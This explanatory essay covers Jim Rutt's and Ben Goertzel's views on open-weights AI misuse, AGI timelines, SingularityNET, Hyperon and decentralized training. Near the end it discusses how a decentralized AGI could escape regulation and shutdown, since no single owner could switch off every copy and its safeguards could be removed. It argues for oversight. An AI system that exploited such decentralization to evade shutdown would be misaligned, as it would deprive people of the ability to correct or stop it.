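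A person who knows the answer may still be unable to do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research group Active Site reported a randomized trial in which 153 novices tried laboratory tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. About 5 per cent of those with language models completed the main sequence, against about 7 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The language-model group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the true effect could have been anything from slightly lowering the chance of success to more than doubling it.

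That result supports Chau's view for beginners using the models of mid-2025, but it is less reassuring about later models or people with some training. The danger depends on how many groups want to cause a plague and lack only the skill. Suppose there were ten, each with a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance of at least one success would be nearly 10 per cent in a year and about 63 per cent over ten years. With only one group, the ten-year figure would be just under 10 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the absence of an attack so far is weak evidence of what will happen when the tools improve.

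In Axios' *OpenAI's warning*, an interview about the company's policy proposals, the speaker says extremely capable open models with strong biology skills are not far off. OpenAI sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to worry about open ones. But the speaker also says companies can't provide safety alone and society has to become more resilient, which is close to Rutt's view that people must learn to live with the technology. In biology, resilience would include checking orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early and making vaccines faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, warns that nobody can recall open weights and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. It also recognizes that open weights benefit research and people with little money.

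### Cyberattacks

Hackers can also use a model without an owner watching. The Centre for Future Generations notes that people can fine-tune an open-weights model for almost anything, from customer service to an automated cyberattack. The Axios interviewer says AI companies frequently warn that a world-shaking cyberattack could come that year.

The owner of a closed model can cancel a suspicious account, though the attacker may open another. Attackers are also hard to identify, because a company's own security staff look for the same weaknesses to repair them.

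Rutt's advice to deal with the technology works better for hacking than for biology. Defenders can install updates, require a second proof of identity at login and use the same AI to look for weaknesses, much as email companies kept improving their filters. But this works only while they have time to make repairs. *Did we already reach AGI?* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026) discusses what happens if AI finds weaknesses faster than people can fix them. Organizations with few technical staff, such as a small hospital with one computer technician, would be in trouble long before Google.

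### The learner driver

Rutt was also calm about open language models because he didn't think they could lead by themselves to the first risk on his list, a runaway superintelligence. In 2023 he put the chance of a language model directly causing one at zero. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at almost everything, would also need other kinds of software. In 2024 he expected AGI in 10 to 20 years.

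Rutt proposed a test in his February 2025 conversation with Chau. He said a 16-year-old American with an IQ of 90 can usually drive tolerably after a couple of weeks of practice with a parent. In his test, an AI with no training in driving would get only what such a teenager has seen since the age of four, as a passenger, in the street and in films, plus a couple of books about driving. To pass, it would have to drive as well as the teenager does after three months with a learner's permit. Waymo's driverless taxis don't pass, because the company used enormous amounts of driving data. Rutt wanted to see a machine learn a new skill from little experience, as a teenager does by drawing on what he learned from using climbing frames and lawnmowers.

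By October 2025 Rutt was less certain. He told Soares that he would still bet against language models reaching AGI, but wouldn't "bet the house". He thought the two best models had begun that August to reason about scientific theory like an average doctoral student with a good supervisor. They could also write software. Language models weren't originally designed to do either, and the two abilities together might allow one to discover a better kind of AI.

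Progress since then has made this route more plausible. By late 2026 AI agents were often finishing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. But these achievements don't show that a model can learn to drive with as little experience as a teenager needs. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), recorded in July, describes models that still struggled with complicated practical work. Researchers were testing them by having them run a real café and shop, which meant dealing with staff, suppliers and government forms. Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, still thinks the age of AGI may already have begun. It hasn't by Rutt's test, but that test may not matter much if a model that fails it can do the research that leads to one that passes.

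It matters even less for misuse, because a model doesn't need to be able to drive a car to explain why a virus experiment failed or write a program that steals passwords.

If AGI needs a different design, it could be harder to control. Rutt and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel once estimated that a system based more on explicit symbols might reach human level on about a thousand ordinary processor cores, using less than a megawatt of power. Such a system could escape Rutt's "priesthood of the power supply", which would supervise only large chip centres and facilities able to generate at least a megawatt.

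Rutt wanted the American government to fund a major programme of independent research on the extreme risks, and in 2024 he again called for public funding for researchers, including Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom. But he had little faith that the government could use the findings. He told Chau in 2023 that he hoped political gridlock would prevent Congress from doing anything about AI "until it's way too late". If researchers found that a model could help a beginner make a virus, someone would need the authority to stop its developer from publishing the weights.

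## Rutt and Goertzel's decentralized AI network

Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularized the term AGI, goes further than Rutt in wanting AGI to be open source and to run on many machines in many countries, with no single owner. His project SingularityNET is meant to provide the network for this. Rutt interviewed him repeatedly between 2019 and 2024 and held the project's token, but he was never sure that the network would work.

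### Why Goertzel wants no owner

Goertzel had the idea when the web was new. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 episode of Liron Shapira's podcast, he recalled thinking that AI should develop without a central controller, as the internet had. His first AI company, Webmind, tried to build a mind out of programs spread across the internet. It ran out of money when the dotcom boom ended in 2001.

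In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, from July 2019, Goertzel said that companies and governments used AI mostly for selling, spying, killing and gambling (advertising, surveillance, weapons and finance). He didn't expect to abolish these uses, but he wanted a larger share of AI to be used for teaching, medicine, science and art. If existing programs develop into AGI, he would rather they be ones that cure people than ones that sell them things.

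Google's founders seemed pretty decent to Goertzel, but a public company has to put its best AI where the money is, which for Google meant advertising. The profits pay for more data and computing power, which lead to better AI. Goertzel hoped to start a similar cycle in a network that nobody owned, where customers would attract developers and developers would attract more customers. The network could succeed without destroying the large companies. Linux runs most servers and, through Android, most phones, and it never ruined Apple or Microsoft.

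Rutt told Goertzel that SingularityNET had attracted him because it was independent of the big companies, and he saw few other trends in that direction. By January 2021 he also had a personal reason, because Facebook had recently banned him. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 025* (2021), he and Goertzel discussed how the ban might have happened and whether to move the Game B group off Facebook.

### How SingularityNET works

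A developer runs an AI program on any computer they like and publishes a machine-readable description of what it does. A customer's software searches the network for a service that offers to do the job. The service does the work on its own machine, and the customer pays in the project's crypto token. The network uses a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, so it can operate without a central controller.

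Services can also pay one another for work. Suppose a publisher pays ten tokens for an English summary of a German lecture. The service that takes the order might pay three tokens to a transcriber and two to a translator, and keep five for writing the summary. None of them needs information about how the others work. Goertzel called this an economy of minds, and thought the payments would help show which programs were contributing most.

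A marketplace like this needs both buyers and sellers to be useful. In 2019 Goertzel planned to find the buyers first through a new company, Singularity Studio, which would sell risk-management software to financial firms. The software would use services on the network, and part of each licence fee would be converted into tokens. His own staff would write most of the first services. Rutt thought the experiment was worth trying, but said nobody knew whether the network would reach critical mass or whether the token would help or hinder it.

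Five years later, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 260*, from October 2024, Rutt asked how much real work the network was doing. Goertzel replied that people used crypto networks for little except trading cryptocurrencies. SingularityNET's music and sound programs had hundreds of thousands of users, but none was among the leading music apps.

Rutt didn't want to count finance as real work, and called Wall Street a parasite (he later said he was partly joking). Trent McConaghy, the other guest, objected. He had spent six weeks in Argentina when prices were doubling every year, and had paid his hotel each week with a backpack full of cash. People there were using crypto tokens with a stable value to escape inflation. That is a real service, but it is little evidence of whether anyone needs a crypto network for AI.

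Goertzel had also expected developers to run services on their own machines, but most did not know enough about cloud computing and preferred to pay someone to host their programs. SingularityNET therefore began buying supercomputers. Anyone may set up a competing server farm without permission, but if most developers use SingularityNET's machines, the network will be largely centralized in practice.

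### Where Hyperon fits in

SingularityNET is a place to run AI programs, and OpenCog Hyperon is the program that Goertzel hopes will become AGI. He explained it to Rutt in November 2023, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 211*, and they returned to it two months later in *EP 217 Ben Goertzel on a New Framework for AGI* (2024).

Hyperon is built around a metagraph, a huge web of facts, memories and procedures in which a link can point to another link. For instance, one link might record that a cup is on a table, and a second link to the first might record that this is 90 per cent certain. The metagraph also contains the programs that work on it, written in a language called MeTTa, so Hyperon can look for patterns in its own methods and rewrite them. Language models have a supporting role in Hyperon, whereas in Goertzel's view OpenAI puts them at the centre and has them call on other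 tools.

Rutt knew the older version, OpenCog, well. By his own account, he had argued that it must be distributed when everyone else on the project told him he was wrong. He and Goertzel had made a very rough estimate of a thousand machines, and Rutt thought the true number might be 200 or 20,000.

A distributed system divides its work among many machines, but one company can own them all and keep them in one building. A decentralized system also divides ownership of the machines. Goertzel told Rutt that running Hyperon on a blockchain-based network did not make the AI smarter, though he was pleased that it no longer slowed things down as much as it once would have. Rutt's technical argument for using a thousand computers therefore doesn't justify having a thousand owners, which has to be defended on political grounds.

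### One token, three organizations

In March 2024 SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Fetch runs a network of AI agents much like SingularityNET's. Ocean, McConaghy's project, lets people sell the use of data without handing it over. In his example, a researcher with the right token could run a calculation on his DNA, and perhaps on a million other people's, without downloading any of it.

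Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol merged their tokens but kept separate staff and managers. According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, holders of SingularityNET's AGIX token or Ocean's token could exchange them for Fetch's at a fixed rate. Rutt had misread an early draft of the plan as an ordinary corporate merger. Once corrected, he compared it to three companies combining their shares into one stock and otherwise staying separate. By October 2024, the merged token had a total value of about $4.2 billion. Goertzel and McConaghy had talked for years about joint projects without doing much, and Goertzel hoped a shared token would give them a reason to start.

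Rutt told listeners at the beginning of the episode that he had long held AGIX and Ocean tokens. He got them at or near their first public sale and had bought no more in the past year. He didn't say how many he owned. He stood to gain if listeners became enthusiastic, but he told his guests that talk about tokens made his eyes glaze over, and he later gave several reasons why their plan might fail.

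Ocean left the alliance in October 2025, with immediate effect, saying it wanted independent control of its token's economics. Forkast also reports that the partners had trouble combining Fetch-style agent software, written in Python, with MeTTa. The analysis firm Bubblemaps said Ocean appeared to have converted 661 million of its own tokens into about 286 million of Fetch's. By 14 October nearly 270 million of these, worth $120 million, had gone to the Binance exchange or a private dealer, according to Unchained. Fetch's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of making unauthorized transfers.

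Blockchain records can show that tokens moved, but not whether anyone broke an agreement. Still, the quarrel exposed a weakness in the arrangement Rutt had found interesting. If one partner sells a large number of shared tokens, the other partners' savings lose value, and without common management they can't prevent the sale.

### Rutt's doubts about speed and value

People had pitched Rutt more decentralized web projects and Twitter clones than he could count. When he looked into them, he usually decided they wouldn't work because they were slow, added overhead and made it hard to search many machines at once. A calculation (not Rutt's) illustrates the search problem. If each of 100 machines has a 99 per cent chance of replying within a second, the chance that all of them do is about 37 per cent. Otherwise, the user has to wait for the slowest machine or accept an incomplete answer.

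Rutt thought users wouldn't care where a service ran if it offered better value, so to win, the network had to offer better value before the large companies did.

Goertzel agreed with much of this. He said decentralized systems were still less efficient and harder to use, and created legal complications for large businesses. He proposed building an early form of AGI much cleverer than GPT-5 or GPT-6 and running it on the network. He thought people would use it because it was amazing, as long as the network didn't get in the way. Goertzel told Shapira in 2026 that Hyperon's infrastructure basically worked, but his team was still moving two decades of prototypes onto it.

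If the plan succeeds, it will be because of Hyperon, not the network. Hyperon is also open source, so Amazon or Google could run it on their own faster servers. Goertzel told Rutt in 2023 that this didn't worry him, because every complicated AI system has its own lore, the many small adjustments that outsiders take a long time to learn. He was confident that his team could reach AGI with the code before Google could. He may be right, but the advantage would then depend on what a couple of dozen people know, which is an odd basis for a decentralized system.

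### Can incentives produce intelligence?

McConaghy gave Rutt a different answer, calling incentives the superpower of decentralized technology. One person or small team wrote Bitcoin's software, and the promise of payment persuaded strangers to build what he described as the most powerful computer in the world. He thought the same method could be used to pay people to train and run AI.

Rutt took this seriously, but he said the network would also need emergence, with the parts together doing something none could do alone. He compared incentives to spilled sugar, which might attract ants without the ants ever building a starship. He had worked on and off for almost 30 years with evolutionary computing, in which programs improve through variation and selection, and he still found emergence hard to understand even in toy examples. Goertzel replied that people can make something work without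 truly understanding it, as they have with the neural networks behind language models.

Goertzel added that ant colonies do have emergence but cannot keep transforming themselves into something new. He thought a network like the alliance's could support that kind of ongoing change. But he admitted that neither SingularityNET nor Fetch had yet shown impressive intelligence arising from its agents working together. He also thought Hyperon was a more likely route to AGI than a crowd of independent programs, so his view on this was closer to Rutt's than it seemed in their argument about ants.

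The comparison with Bitcoin is weaker than McConaghy made it sound. Bitcoin pays for answers to a numerical puzzle, and any computer can check those answers almost instantly. A medical diagnosis or a legal opinion is much harder to check, so a network that pays for them automatically may pay for answers that only look good.

Incentives should work better when results can be checked quickly. Ocean's Predictoor pays for forecasts such as whether Bitcoin's price will rise or fall in the next five minutes, and McConaghy said that it handled about $100 million a month. He hoped to extend it to weather and energy, where a forecaster's mistakes also become obvious. This could produce a useful prediction service, but it would still be far from a general intelligence.

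### An AGI that nobody is responsible for

Goertzel told Rutt that regulators would face a new situation, because no single company would be responsible for an AGI on a decentralized network. The AGI would be open-source code, with different people running copies in different countries. He told Shapira that having no owner or controller was either essential or really scary, depending on how much one trusted Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping.

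Decentralization makes the system harder to capture. A government can order a company to hand over or shut down a closed model, but if it closes all the network's hosts in its own country, the copies abroad keep running.

The same feature makes it hard to trace who is responsible when something goes wrong. A medical service on the network might recommend a fatal dose because of a faulty calculation it bought from a service overseas. The patient's family could sue the company that sold the advice, but that company might not know who ran the faulty program.

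Goertzel overstated both the freedom and the lack of responsibility. Courts can pursue hosts, sellers, and the foundations that pay the developers. The network also depends on centralized exchanges, which a government could target if it wanted to hurt the network. In October 2024, the merged token was still trading under Fetch's old symbol, FET, because the partners needed exchanges such as Binance to agree to the change.

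Goertzel's own research is a stronger reason to want someone in charge. In 2025 he tried to work out mathematically whether an AI that rewrites itself would keep its original goals. He convinced himself that a beneficial superintelligence probably could, but he couldn't prove it for a system barely as intelligent as a person, so he expects to learn partly by experiment. His team's OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with Hyperon's memory, now tests changes on a copy of itself first.

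That is a sensible precaution, but anyone who runs open-source software can remove it. Learning by experiment also requires someone who can stop an experiment that goes badly. A company with a closed model can at least switch off its own servers, but nobody could switch off every copy of Goertzel's AGI.

### The network in 2026

When Goertzel spoke to Shapira, the alliance's token was worth $541 million in total, about 87 per cent less than when he and McConaghy spoke to Rutt. That figure measures what investors will pay and is weak evidence of how much AI work the network does. The alliance also planned to launch its own blockchain, designed for Hyperon, around the end of 2026. Forkast, in an undated report written after Ocean's departure, described it as still in development and risky for serious AI work.

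Goertzel expected the network's largest user to be OpenBGI, an organization he was setting up with a commercial arm and a non-profit one. A professional might pay OpenBGI $500 a month for an AI assistant, and the system would convert the dollars into tokens behind the scenes. The plan closely resembles the one he described to Rutt in 2019, when Singularity Studio was supposed to bring in the customers. In both plans, Goertzel's own venture creates much of the demand. The network would have better evidence in its favor if a company with no connection to him chose it because it was cheaper or better.

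He had more reason to be satisfied with his early bet on agents that pay one another. He said that few people took the idea seriously in 2017 and that everyone now accepts it. However, agents within one company can share work without a token, and agents from different companies can pay each other in ordinary money.

### Training across many sites

SingularityNET mainly connects finished programs. Training a single large model on computers in many places is harder, and it matters more to Rutt's hopes for people outside the large companies, who can't afford a data centre full of chips. He told Chau on The Jim Rutt Show in February 2025 that he had been watching attempts to do this for two and a half years. He thought the problem was fundamentally hard for mathematical reasons, but said a solution would be huge. Chau thought it was more an engineering problem, because moving the data takes so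 long.

In ordinary training, machines repeatedly exchange and combine their updates to the model. For a model with ten billion parameters, each exchange might involve about 20 gigabytes. A fast data-centre link carrying 50 gigabytes a second would transfer this in less than half a second, while a home connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 27 minutes. Over 100,000 exchanges, the transfers alone would take about five years on the home connection.

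One solution is to communicate less often. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, has each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before combining the results. With one exchange every 500 steps, the five years of waiting in the example would shrink to less than four days. But each site still needs hardware powerful enough to train a full copy, which excludes most home computers.

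In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on computers contributed from around the world. This was an advance on connecting finished programs. However, the contributors were improving an existing open-weights model from Alibaba, whose most expensive training had already been done centrally.
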